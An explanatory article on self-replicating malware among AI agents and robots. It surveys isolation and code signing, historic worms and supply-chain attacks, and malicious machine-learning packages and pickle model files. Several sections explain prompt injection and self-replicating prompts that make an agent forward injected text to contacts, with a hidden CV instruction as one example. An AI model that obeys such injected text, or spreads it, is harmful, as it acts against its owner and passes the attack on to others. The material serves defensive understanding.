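# Malware that spreads between AI agents and robots, and how isolation and code signing hold up against it

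## Malware, AI agents, robots, isolation and signatures

Malware is software, or instructions to software, that makes a system act against its owner's interests. A worm is malware that copies itself from one system to the next without a person's help. Worms have historically spread between ordinary computers, but AI agents and robots can also host them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a shell (a text interface for running commands), a browser or a messaging account. For security purposes, a modern robot is several networked computers attached to motors and sensors. Malicious code or text can pass between agents through messages, shared files, add-ons and software packages, and between robots through radio, cables and software updates.

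Defenders rely heavily on isolation and code signing. Isolation limits what a system can reach and what can reach it. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a file so that others can check who released it and whether it has changed since. Both methods predate programs that might take instructions from any text they read.

### Viruses, worms and trojans

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines malware in its glossary as software or firmware (the low-level software inside a device) intended to perform an unauthorized process that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. That definition covers only code, but malware aimed at AI agents may consist entirely of sentences, so the term has to cover instructions as well.

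Older terms classify malware by how it spreads. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), by the Purdue computer scientist Spafford, restates the definitions he proposed in 1989. A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and cannot run until someone runs the host program. A worm runs independently and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. NIST's glossary defines a trojan horse as a program that appears useful but has a hidden and potentially malicious function. A trojan need not copy itself, because the victim installs it.

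The ILOVEYOU email of May 2000 is hard to classify. It mailed itself onward, but only after someone opened the attachment, so Spafford placed it nearer to the trojans. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) listed it as a worm of the kind that needs a human to start it. An AI agent can open a message and act on it, so a text that would need a gullible reader to spread among people can spread among agents with no person involved. By the definition above, such a text is a worm.

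Malware can arrive inside something the victim wanted. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software, models or updates they already trust. A package registry is a public store, such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript), from which developers and build systems download software. A skill is an add-on that any user can install for an AI agent, usually consisting of written instructions with or without code.

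### The three steps of a worm

Every worm has to reach a target, run there, and send itself on. Weaver and colleagues classified worms in a similar way, by how they find targets, what carries them there, and what activates them.

The crudest way for a worm to find targets is scanning, or probing network addresses until a vulnerable machine answers. Scanning looks unlike normal traffic, so network devices can detect and throttle it. A topological worm instead reads the victim's records of other machines, such as address lists, and contacts only those. Weaver and colleagues pointed out that each infected machine then needs only a few connections, all to places it would normally contact, so a defender watching one machine may see nothing odd. A passive worm waits for other machines to contact it instead of searching for them. Some worms also hide by embedding themselves in ordinary messages.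 An AI agent with a contact list and a messaging account lets a worm spread in these less noticeable ways.

A worm that reaches a new machine can take anywhere from an instant to weeks to start running. The slowest worms need a person to open a file. Slightly faster ones plant a file that runs when somebody restarts the machine or logs in. Worms that run through scheduled processes are faster still, and Weaver and colleagues gave the example of programs that download and install updates automatically. Early versions of these programs did not check where an update came from, so an attacker only had to send a false one. Once the program checks signatures, the attacker may need the private keys of both the update server and the code signer. The fastest worms start themselves by exploiting a flaw in a service that is always on. An AI agent that checks its inbox every few minutes resembles a scheduled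 process, because it will soon read a malicious message without anyone deciding that it should.

To send itself on, a worm needs an outgoing route and the authority to use it, such as an open network connection, a stolen password or an account the victim is already logged in to. A defence that blocks any one step stops the spread, although it may not prevent harm to systems already infected. Worms that combine several methods are harder to stop, because a defence against one method leaves the others open. Many worms are also built for persistence, the ability to survive a restart or a new session.

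### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is built around a model that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. The model works only on its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at one time. An ordinary program fills that window with the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever else the task calls for. When the model outputs a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the window and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the task ends. Web pages, emails, documents and messages from other agents all enter the window as results of tool calls.

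Malware can persist between an agent's sessions in two kinds of stored text, memory and configuration files. Memory consists of notes that the agent writes and later reads back. Configuration files hold standing settings and instructions, which the program loads when it starts or when a developer opens a project. According to an undated post by Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools, researchers found that ChainDrop, a worm in the npm registry, had altered the project configuration for a coding agent so that just opening an affected project could trigger the malicious code.

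Some agents call a model on a provider's servers. Others use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so no provider can cut off access to it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases to explain why text can act as an instruction. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form field and a poorly written website executes them. Programmers can prevent this completely by passing the field to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives developer instructions and outside text as one sequence and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from that sequence.

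In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Developers can train models to give priority to genuine instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. He says these measures make attacks less likely to succeed but do not create the missing boundary, and the problem may never be fully solved. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

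The harm an injected sentence can do depends on the model's tools. In a chatbot without tools, it can produce a bad answer. For an agent with a shell and an email account, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to both. He therefore puts more weight on fixed limits outside the model than on filtering its input. He also cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

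A self-replicating prompt is an injected instruction that also makes the agent pass the instruction on. It completes all three steps of a worm using the agent's normal functions, so it does not need a software flaw in the usual sense. A message reaches the agent, the model processes it, which takes the place of running code, and the agent's messaging tool sends the text to the next victim.

### The parts of a robot

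A typical mobile robot has a main computer, often running Linux, that handles cameras, navigation and networking, and small controllers that drive the motors and manage the battery. The main computer also sends movement commands to the controllers, so malware that takes it over can usually send them too, which can cause physical damage.

Radio links are the most accessible way into a robot. Many robots use Wi-Fi for control and data, Bluetooth for setup from a phone, and sometimes a mobile-phone connection. Bluetooth and Wi-Fi let a robot contact others nearby without the internet, and a robot that moves comes within range of new ones. Service ports, such as USB or Ethernet sockets behind a panel, give direct access to technicians and to anyone else who can briefly connect a cable unobserved.

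An update channel delivers a maker's new software to devices or programs already in use. A fleet server assigns tasks to all of an operator's robots, collects their status reports and, in some systems, distributes their updates. An infected robot may reach a few neighbours by radio, but a compromised fleet server or update channel can reach the whole fleet at once. Some robots also use a language model to interpret speech or plan tasks, which exposes them to prompt injection.

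### Isolation, from strongest to weakest

A system is air-gapped if it has no network connection, wired or wireless, to the outside. A robot with its Bluetooth on is not air-gapped, even if its network cable is unplugged. An air gap blocks the routes that most worms use, but malware can still get in on things people carry across, such as a USB drive or a technician's laptop.

The next strongest form of isolation is to run risky work on a separate machine, which may still have a network connection. Malware on that machine shares no memory or disk with the owner's main computer, so it can spread further only by crossing the network or using an account that both machines share.

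A virtual machine imitates a separate computer in software. A program called a hypervisor provides simulated hardware, and a complete second operating system runs on that hardware. To break out, malware needs a flaw in the hypervisor or its simulated devices, or an opening the operator made on purpose, such as a shared folder.

Containers are a lighter form of isolation. A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network, but those programs share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to hardware and files. One exploitable kernel flaw or overly permissive setting can open the whole host to attack. Process limits are weaker still. They leave a program running alongside the others, and their protection depends on the rules for which files it may open, which requests it may make of the kernel, and how much memory it may use.

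Network segmentation and egress control act on traffic, so engineers can add them to any of these arrangements. Segmentation divides a network into zones and permits only chosen connections between them, so a worm stays in the zone where it started unless a permitted connection can carry it. Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact, but malware can still come through a permitted address, such as the package registry that a coding agent usually needs.

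The ranking is rough, because a virtual machine that shares the owner's folders and passwords may protect less than a strict container that holds neither. A sandbox is therefore best defined by its effect, as an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. Sandboxes for AI agents commonly combine several layers. Credentials deserve as much attention as isolation, because an agent logged in to its owner's email can send a self-replicating prompt to everyone in the address book without escaping even a flawless virtual machine.

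### What a signature proves

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure that code signing uses. The signer first generates a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, the signer runs it through a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string called the digest. Even a tiny change to the file yields a different digest. The signer combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, and sends it with the file. The recipient recomputes the file's digest and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has altered the file, or signed it with another key, the check fails.

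In a small example of RSA, one of the three techniques that the standard approves, the public key is the numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the digest is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the digest. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and real schemes also pad the digest before signing.

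The recipient must also know who owns the public key. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the usual solution, in which a certification authority confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate that ties the signer to the key. The recipient's device holds a short list of authorities or keys that it trusts from the start. Secure boot applies the same check at start-up, so a device runs only software signed with a trusted key.

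A valid signature therefore establishes integrity (the file has not changed since signing) and origin (who controlled it at that time), but not that the content is harmless. Cooper and colleagues list theft of the private key and the signing of malicious code as threats to a signing system, and in either case the recipient's check succeeds. A provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file, does not establish that the file is harmless either. npm's documentation page *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee a package is free of malicious code, but gives developers a link to source code that they can inspect. According to Harness, some of the malicious ChainDrop packages had valid provenance because the attackers had published them through legitimate build systems.

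Signing also doesn't cover most of what an agent reads. Web pages and chat messages rarely carry a signature that an agent checks. Even when a system verifies the sender, a message from an infected agent passes because it comes from the real account.

### The reproduction number

Whether a worm spreads or fizzles out depends on an average that epidemiologists use for diseases. The reproduction number is the average number of new systems that one infected system infects. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, explains the threshold at one: if each case causes exactly one more, the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. For a worm the number is a product:

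R = contacts per cycle × chance of infection per contact × cycles until clean-up

A cycle can be any fixed period, such as the interval at which agents check their messages. If an infected agent contacts 5 others per cycle, each contact has a 10% chance of infecting, and the owner cleans up after 4 cycles, then R = 5 × 0.10 × 4 = 2. Each generation of infections is twice the size of the one before, so the tenth generation after the first agent has 1,024 members. If segmentation halves the contacts and a better filter halves the chance of infection, R falls to 2.5 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.5, and the expected total number of infected agents, including the first, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. Either measure alone would have left R at 1. A defence that fails half the time can therefore help end an outbreak if other defences work alongside it. Halving the clean-up time would also halve R, which is one reason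 persistence matters to attackers.

Estimates of R are only as reliable as their inputs. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of a worm that spreads among agents built on the open-source program OpenClaw, projects values of 21 to 32, but it assumes five contacts per cycle and a 5% chance of clean-up in each cycle.

The product holds only early in an outbreak, when nearly every contact can still be infected. Later, some contacts are already infected or immune, for instance because they were patched. Brouwer corrects for this by multiplying R by the share of the population that is still susceptible. With R = 2, growth stops once half the systems are infected or immune. The formula also assumes that systems mix evenly. A fleet server in contact with every robot, or a package that thousands of projects download, can infect far more systems than the average.

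## Worms, air gaps and signed updates before AI agents, 1988 to 2020

In 1988 the Internet linked more than 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, laboratories and government agencies, and nobody was responsible for its security as a whole. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, the early network's managers believed that each site could best judge how much protection its own machines needed. Classified government and military systems were more strongly isolated because they ran on physically separate networks. Over the next three decades, four attacks showed how well physical separation worked and what could get past a trusted login, key or update channel.

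### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released a worm that reached thousands of computers by the next morning. The *New York Times* soon named Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell University, as its author. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes four ways the worm broke into computers, two of which relied on programming flaws. One flaw was in a widely used mail program, which accepted commands from strangers if an administrator had left its testing option on. The other was in a program that answered questions about a site's users. It reserved a fixed amount of memory for each request, so an over-long request could overwrite adjacent memory and let the worm take control.

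The worm's other two ways in did not depend on a software flaw. It guessed passwords by trying each user's own name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the dictionary stored on the machine. Some sites reported that it guessed more than half of their passwords this way. It also used "trusted hosts", which let users move between machines without retyping a password. The worm read the lists of trusted machines to find its next targets, so it was a topological worm as defined in the previous section. A machine that accepted a guessed password or a connection from a trusted neighbour was applying its rules correctly, because the login check established which account was in use and the worm was using a real one.

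The 1988 Morris worm destroyed no files but overloaded machines by infecting them repeatedly. Each copy was supposed to check for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two would eventually quit. One copy in seven skipped this check, possibly so that defenders could not stop the worm with a decoy.

The Morris worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers, but the evidence for that figure is weak. GAO reported that it came from applying an estimated 10% infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who polled users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's estimate that the worm infected under 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000.

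Physical separation kept the worm out of classified systems. Many sites hurriedly disconnected from the Internet, which protected them but also cut them off from the people writing the fixes. Spafford forwarded a warning at 8:18 a.m. on 3 November, but his own first message about the worm did not reach the University of Maryland until nine that evening. A set of patches that Berkeley programmers sent out that evening arrived corrupted. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no specialist in the affected operating system on site, and its staff received conflicting advice and struggled to tell which fix was reliable. Signed patches would have helped them. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected.

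The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT had five people at its centre and more than 100 specialists on call, and it could recommend action but not order it. GAO dates its founding to mid-November, while Spafford says a separate break-in on 29 November prompted it. CERT was meant to coordinate warnings and fixes, but fixes only help if people install them. In late 1988, intruders got into several sites through a flaw in a file-transfer program that Berkeley had patched in October. The research organisation Mitre had patched many of its computers, but not the one the intruders entered. GAO also noted that publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so administrators have to install the patch before attackers use the flaw.

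### Stuxnet, 2010

The Morris worm could travel only over networks, so a machine without a network connection was safe from it. Stuxnet was designed to reach such machines. The *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), from the antivirus company Symantec, describes the worm's target as Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves, motors and pumps. Engineers usually program these controllers from a Windows computer that never connects to an outside network. Stuxnet looked for those computers, changed the code they loaded onto the controllers, and hid the changes from anyone who checked.

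Stuxnet had several ways to spread. On a local network it used flaws in Windows, shared folders, and a database password that Siemens had built into its own software. It could also infect the project files in which engineers kept their controller programs, so that it ran when someone opened a project. To cross an air gap it copied itself onto removable drives, and a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files let it run automatically from an infected drive. These methods are known from analysis of the code. Symantec also inferred that the worm first spread through an organisation's network and then reached the isolated computer on a drive, but the company labelled that scenario speculation.

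Because the air gap probably kept the target computer from contacting the attackers, Stuxnet had to carry everything it needed for the sabotage. Infected machines on the same local network also passed newer versions to each other, so an update could reach machines that had no route to the Internet. The air gap denied the attackers remote control of the target computer, but it didn't keep the worm out, because people still needed to carry files across.

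By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. It counted them by monitoring traffic to the attackers' servers, so the total excludes machines that could not reach those servers, including any behind an air gap. In late August, new reports from Iran stopped, and Symantec thought the most likely reason was that Iran had blocked connections to the servers. Blocking outbound connections this way would have cut off the attackers, but it would also have prevented researchers from tracking the outbreak there.

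Each copy of the worm also kept a record of the computers it had passed through, which let Symantec trace about 12,000 of the infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Stuxnet had built-in limits on its spread, such as deleting itself from a USB drive after the third infection and, in the known configuration, no longer infecting machines after 24 June 2012. It still reached 1,800 network domains, probably through partner organisations.

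Code signing also failed, because the attackers signed Stuxnet's drivers with other companies' certificates. Drivers are programs that run deep inside Windows. Stuxnet installed two, one to restart the worm whenever the computer started and one to hide its files on removable drives. The earliest sample Symantec found, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. In January 2010 the attackers signed one with a valid certificate belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. An antivirus company reported the worm on 17 June, and Verisign, which had issued the certificate, revoked it on 16 July. The next day researchers identified a new Stuxnet driver with a valid signature from another Taiwanese company, JMicron.

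According to *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010), from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, JMicron had used the same certificate for its own drivers, so the attackers had stolen it. Verisign revoked it on 22 July. It would otherwise have stayed valid until July 2012, according to *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary*, by Sean at the Finnish security firm F-Secure. Nobody has shown publicly how the thieves got the keys. Symantec suggested that someone might have entered the offices of the two companies, which were close together.

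The signature check worked correctly on every computer that ran it, but it could not detect that the wrong people had used the key. Revoking the certificate could fix this only after somebody noticed the theft, which in Realtek's case took nearly six months from the first known signature.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argued that defenders who responded to the Stuxnet worm by emphasising air gaps, antivirus software and patches had failed to understand the attack. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analysed the worm alongside the layout of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. He divided the attack into three layers: ordinary computers that spread the malware, controllers that it manipulated, and centrifuges that it aimed to break. One version took over a controller that managed the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges and let the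 legitimate program run only when the attack code allowed it.

There is good evidence for his view. Someone uploaded an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and no antivirus company recognised it. Stuxnet used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, so prompt patching could not have closed them in time. The earliest known version needed no flaw in Windows and spread only through infected project files. Langner cautioned, however, that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the trouble at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

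### NotPetya, 2017

Stuxnet's attackers had to get their malware onto a drive and wait for someone to plug it in. An attacker who controls an update channel can skip that step, because customers' computers download the malware themselves. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies this way on 27 June 2017. It encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) says the attackers wanted to cause damage and so made recovery very unlikely.

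The attackers distributed NotPetya through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. ESET found a backdoor, a hidden way in, inside one of the program's legitimate modules, and thought it very unlikely that anyone could have added it without M.E.Doc's source code. Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* describes a break-in at the update servers. The attackers may have had access to both the source code and the servers. The difference matters because protecting a server may not help a company whose source code attackers can change. There had been a warning nearly six weeks before NotPetya, when, according to ESET, the same group sent out other ransomware through an M.E.Doc update on 18 May.

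After the update delivered NotPetya to its first victims, the malware spread as a worm across their networks, as The Hill's *NotPetya installed on Ukrainian computers came with an email harvesting backdoor* reported. One of its methods was EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed. WannaCry, the standard example of a worm with a fixed exploit, had used it the month before. Microsoft had issued a patch in March. NotPetya also stole login credentials from infected machines and reused them on others, so one computer that was unpatched or had installed the M.E.Doc update could endanger patched ones on the same network.

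Tom's Hardware reported that the malware hit thousands of companies, including multinationals with operations in Ukraine. Many were far from the original target but were infected because their office networks connected to an infected branch. The malware passed the check of origin because the update really had come from M.E.Doc's channel, and customers had good reason to accept updates from it.

### SolarWinds, 2020

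The US company SolarWinds made Orion, a program that large companies and US government agencies used to manage their internal networks. In December 2020, investigators disclosed that attackers had put a backdoor called Sunburst into Orion's updates. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the attackers first got into SolarWinds' development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion unnoticed.

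The SolarWinds attackers didn't need to steal a signing key, because they attacked an earlier step. Programmers write source code, and a build server compiles it into the program that customers install. *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, describes the tool the attackers placed in the build environment. According to SecurityWeek, the tool checked every second whether the server had started to compile Orion. When it had, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor. Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the attackers had added safeguards to keep the build from failing, since a failed build might have alerted the developers.

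SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its own key and released it in the usual way. A customer who verified the signature would have found it valid, and a reviewer who read only the code that SolarWinds' programmers had written would have missed the backdoor. The signature showed that the file came from SolarWinds, but not whether SolarWinds had meant to include everything in it.

SolarWinds said it had delivered the malicious updates to as many as 18,000 customers, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021). SecurityWeek reported that only a few hundred of them appear to have interested the attackers enough to receive further malware. Sunburst was a trojan that reached customers through the update channel and, unlike NotPetya, did not copy itself from one customer to the next.

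### The Update Framework

Engineers were working on weaknesses in update systems well before these two attacks. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) found that existing systems had little or no defence if someone obtained a signing key. Their proposal became The Update Framework (TUF). According to The Update Framework's *History*, Justin Samuel and Justin Cappos developed the basic technology at the University of Washington in 2009 and wrote the 2010 paper with two researchers from the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. TUF also drew on the design of Tor's own updater. It works with a maker's own update program, giving it a set of signed files to check before it installs anything.

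An ordinary signed update depends on one key. TUF divides the signing among several roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role lists the keys that belong to every role, including itself, so it can replace a stolen key.
- The targets role signs a list of the files that users may install, with the size and digest of each.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version of each targets file.
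- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

An updating program starts with the copy of the root file that came with the software and fetches any newer versions, each of which must be signed with the previous version's keys. It then fetches the timestamp, which identifies the current snapshot, which in turn identifies the list of targets. Finally, it downloads the new software and checks that its digest matches the one in the list.

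The chain prevents some attacks that a plain signature allows. Suppose a maker releases version 5 with a serious flaw and fixes it in version 6. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls a download server could offer it again and it would pass a plain signature check. The Update Framework (TUF) blocks this rollback attack because the updating program records the version numbers it has already received and rejects lower ones. An attacker could also keep showing users an old but genuine list, so that they never learn of version 6. Expiry dates limit this because the program rejects expired timestamps. TUF's list of attacks also includes malicious mirrors, which are copies of the download server that block users from getting updates elsewhere.

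Threshold signatures deal with stolen keys. A role can require signatures from several keys before its statements count, for example any two out of three. If a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining at least two of three is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. The gain depends on independence. Three keys in the same office safe offer little more protection than one, and the Stuxnet attackers managed to obtain signing keys from two different companies.

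The timestamp key has to sign new statements often, so it usually sits on a server that is always online. The root and targets keys can stay offline, out of reach of someone who breaks into that server. Keeping keys offline is harder for a public package registry, where strangers register new projects at all hours and expect to publish immediately. The Morning Paper's *Diplomat* (2016), a summary of a later paper on such registries, points out that even a key locked inside special hardware may not help, because an attacker who controls the server can make the hardware sign malicious packages. The paper's answer is delegation, in which the registry signs a statement that a certain developer's key may sign a certain project, and the developer then signs the releases.

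The Update Framework (TUF) would not have stopped the Morris worm, which used no update channel, although it would have let administrators confirm which patches were genuine. It would not have stopped Stuxnet either, because Stuxnet installed its own drivers. Windows accepted drivers signed by any company with a suitable certificate, so attackers needed to steal only one company's key. Requiring signatures from several keys would have made the attack harder, but Windows had no such rule.

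Whether The Update Framework (TUF) would have stopped NotPetya depends on how much access the attackers had to M.E.Doc's systems. If they controlled only the update servers, TUF with offline targets keys would have stopped the malicious update, because the attackers could not have signed a new list of files. If they could also change the source code, as ESET suspected, M.E.Doc's staff might have unknowingly signed the backdoor.

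TUF would not have stopped SolarWinds, because the maker's own process had produced the malicious file and every keyholder would have had a reason to approve it, whatever the threshold. A better test would have been to build the same source code on two separate systems and compare the files, which would have differed if the attackers had tampered with only one system. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file, and many software projects do not have reproducible builds.

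### Standard advice by 2020

By the end of 2020, security advice rested on four measures familiar from these attacks: patching quickly, segmenting networks, signing updates and protecting the systems that build software. Segmentation had the longest record of success. It kept the Morris worm out of classified systems, and it would have confined NotPetya to fewer offices. An air gap was still the strongest form of segmentation, but after Stuxnet defenders also had to control the drives, laptops and project files that people carried across it.

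Protecting the build process was the newest concern. Krebs on Security warned that attackers could use the SolarWinds method against many other software makers. Defenders therefore had to treat build servers as sensitive systems, limit who could change them, and record how each release was built. Provenance attestations, described in the previous section, are signed records of this kind.

Patching quickly also carried a risk that was easier to see after 2017. Automatic updates are the safest way to patch thousands of machines, but NotPetya's first victims caught it through them. SolarWinds customers who had fallen behind and skipped the affected Orion releases avoided the Sunburst backdoor that prompt updaters installed. Waiting a few days before installing an update gives others time to discover a malicious one, but it leaves known flaws open for longer, and it would not have been enough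 to avoid Sunburst, which went undetected for months.

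## Malware in machine learning packages and model files, 2022 to 2025

Machine learning developers install packages written by others, such as PyTorch, a framework for building and training models. They also download pre-trained models to avoid paying for the training themselves. Between 2022 and 2025, attackers put malware into both. None of the malware described here copied itself, so these programs were trojans rather than worms. But some of them stole passwords and login keys, and the npm worms of 2025 spread using stolen credentials like these.

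### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds alongside its stable versions. In 2022 the nightly build needed a helper package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own package store. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python package index. The standard Python installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's store, so it installed the counterfeit. PyTorch learned of this on 30 December and told everyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux through pip since 25 December to remove it. The stable version was unaffected.

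The counterfeit package contained a program that collected the user's name, the machine's settings, the keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn site names into addresses. Egress rules that cover only web traffic would not have blocked them. The program ran only if some code loaded the package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so many people who installed it may have lost no data.

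The cloud security company Wiz (2022) recorded the uploader's statement that they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data. Outsiders cannot easily check the deletion, and the uploader could have demonstrated the flaw without copying private login keys.

Security researchers call this technique dependency confusion. The installer looked for a package by name and had no rule about who could publish under that name. Signing would have helped only if the installer also knew which signer to expect, because the uploader could have signed the counterfeit with their own key. A sandbox without access to the home directory would have left the program little to steal. PyTorch renamed the helper package and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack.

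### Ultralytics, December 2024

The person who uploaded the false torchtriton had no access to PyTorch's systems. Two years later, an attacker got malware into genuine releases of the Ultralytics package. Ultralytics makes the YOLO software, which recognises objects in images, and *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (Schneier, 2024) put the package's downloads at almost 60 million.

Ultralytics built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks on temporary machines. A file called a workflow lists the steps of each task. Nesbitt (2026), in a talk on the security of Python packages, described how the attacker moved from a workflow that handled outsiders' proposals to the one that published releases:

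1. The attacker submitted a proposed change to the project. A workflow responded by running the attacker's code with some of the project's own privileges, including permission to write to its cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time.
2. The attacker's code planted altered files in the cache and stole an upload password.
3. The publishing workflow fetched the altered files and built them into version 8.3.41, which appeared on PyPI on 4 December, and then into 8.3.42.
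4. The developers noticed the problem and released versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, which HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found to be clean.
5. About 36 hours after the initial attack, according to the security company Socket, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI.

The four malicious releases installed a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reported that a developer found the malware by comparing the package on PyPI with the source code on GitHub. Other developers noticed that Google Colab, a service that provides computers for machine learning, had blocked systems running YOLO.

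In August 2024, Ultralytics patched the flaw that the attacker later used, but another change reintroduced it ten days after the public warning. Running each task on its own temporary machine didn't contain the attack, because a task exposed to outsiders could write to a cache that the publishing task trusted.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains how provenance attestations helped investigators. The attestations for Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 linked them to the project's own workflow, so the malicious code must have been in the source code or been added during the build. This eventually led investigators to the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching changes in the source code, which pointed to a direct upload with an API token, a long-lived password that lets a program publish to PyPI. Ultralytics may have left the token in place when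 it moved to a newer way of publishing. Nesbitt says a stored token was also used to upload 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, but this is inconsistent with their attestations.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", a claim that Socket called unfounded. The attestations on 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were accurate, because Ultralytics' workflow had built those files. As at SolarWinds, the attackers tampered with the software before the signing step. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations, and PyPI accepted them because it does not require any.

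### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. PyTorch saves models with pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file.

Most pickle instructions create simple objects such as numbers and lists. More complicated objects need a function to rebuild them, so pickle also has instructions that fetch a named function from a library and call it with inputs stored in the file. A genuine model file uses these instructions to rebuild the model's arrays of numbers from stored data. A malicious file can use them to call a function that runs commands on the computer while the file loads, even if the victim never uses the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings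 about the problem back to 2011.

Other formats carry a similar risk. Keras, another machine learning framework, lets a model include a "Lambda" layer that can contain Python code. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, also let people attach scripts to datasets, which ran by default when someone loaded the data.

### What researchers found on Hugging Face

In early 2024 the security company JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when a user loaded them. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by HITB (2024), Hugging Face had detected none of them. Most seemed to be harmless tests by researchers or curious users, but JFrog described ten as "truly malicious". JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* examined a malicious model in detail. One of the malicious models JFrog found opened a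 reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine.

For *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues ran a malware detector for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Among 705,991 models, it identified 91 as malicious, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras. The 91 were published between March 2022 and June 2024. The detector also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets, including one that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

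Some of the 91 models were researchers' proofs of concept, so fewer than 91 were meant to do harm, though the intent is not always clear. One account labelled ten malicious models "for research use" and warned against downloading them, but they still connected to outside servers when loaded. The true number of malicious models was probably higher than 91, because a detector finds only what it can recognise. Malicious uploads were most common in the first half of 2024. This may reflect a real increase, or Hugging Face may have deleted older ones before the study began.

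### Scanners and restricted loaders

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code. Some scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and check the functions it calls against a list of dangerous or permitted ones. Others load the file, preferably in a sandbox, and watch what it does. A restricted loader runs on the user's computer and refuses to call any function outside an approved list.

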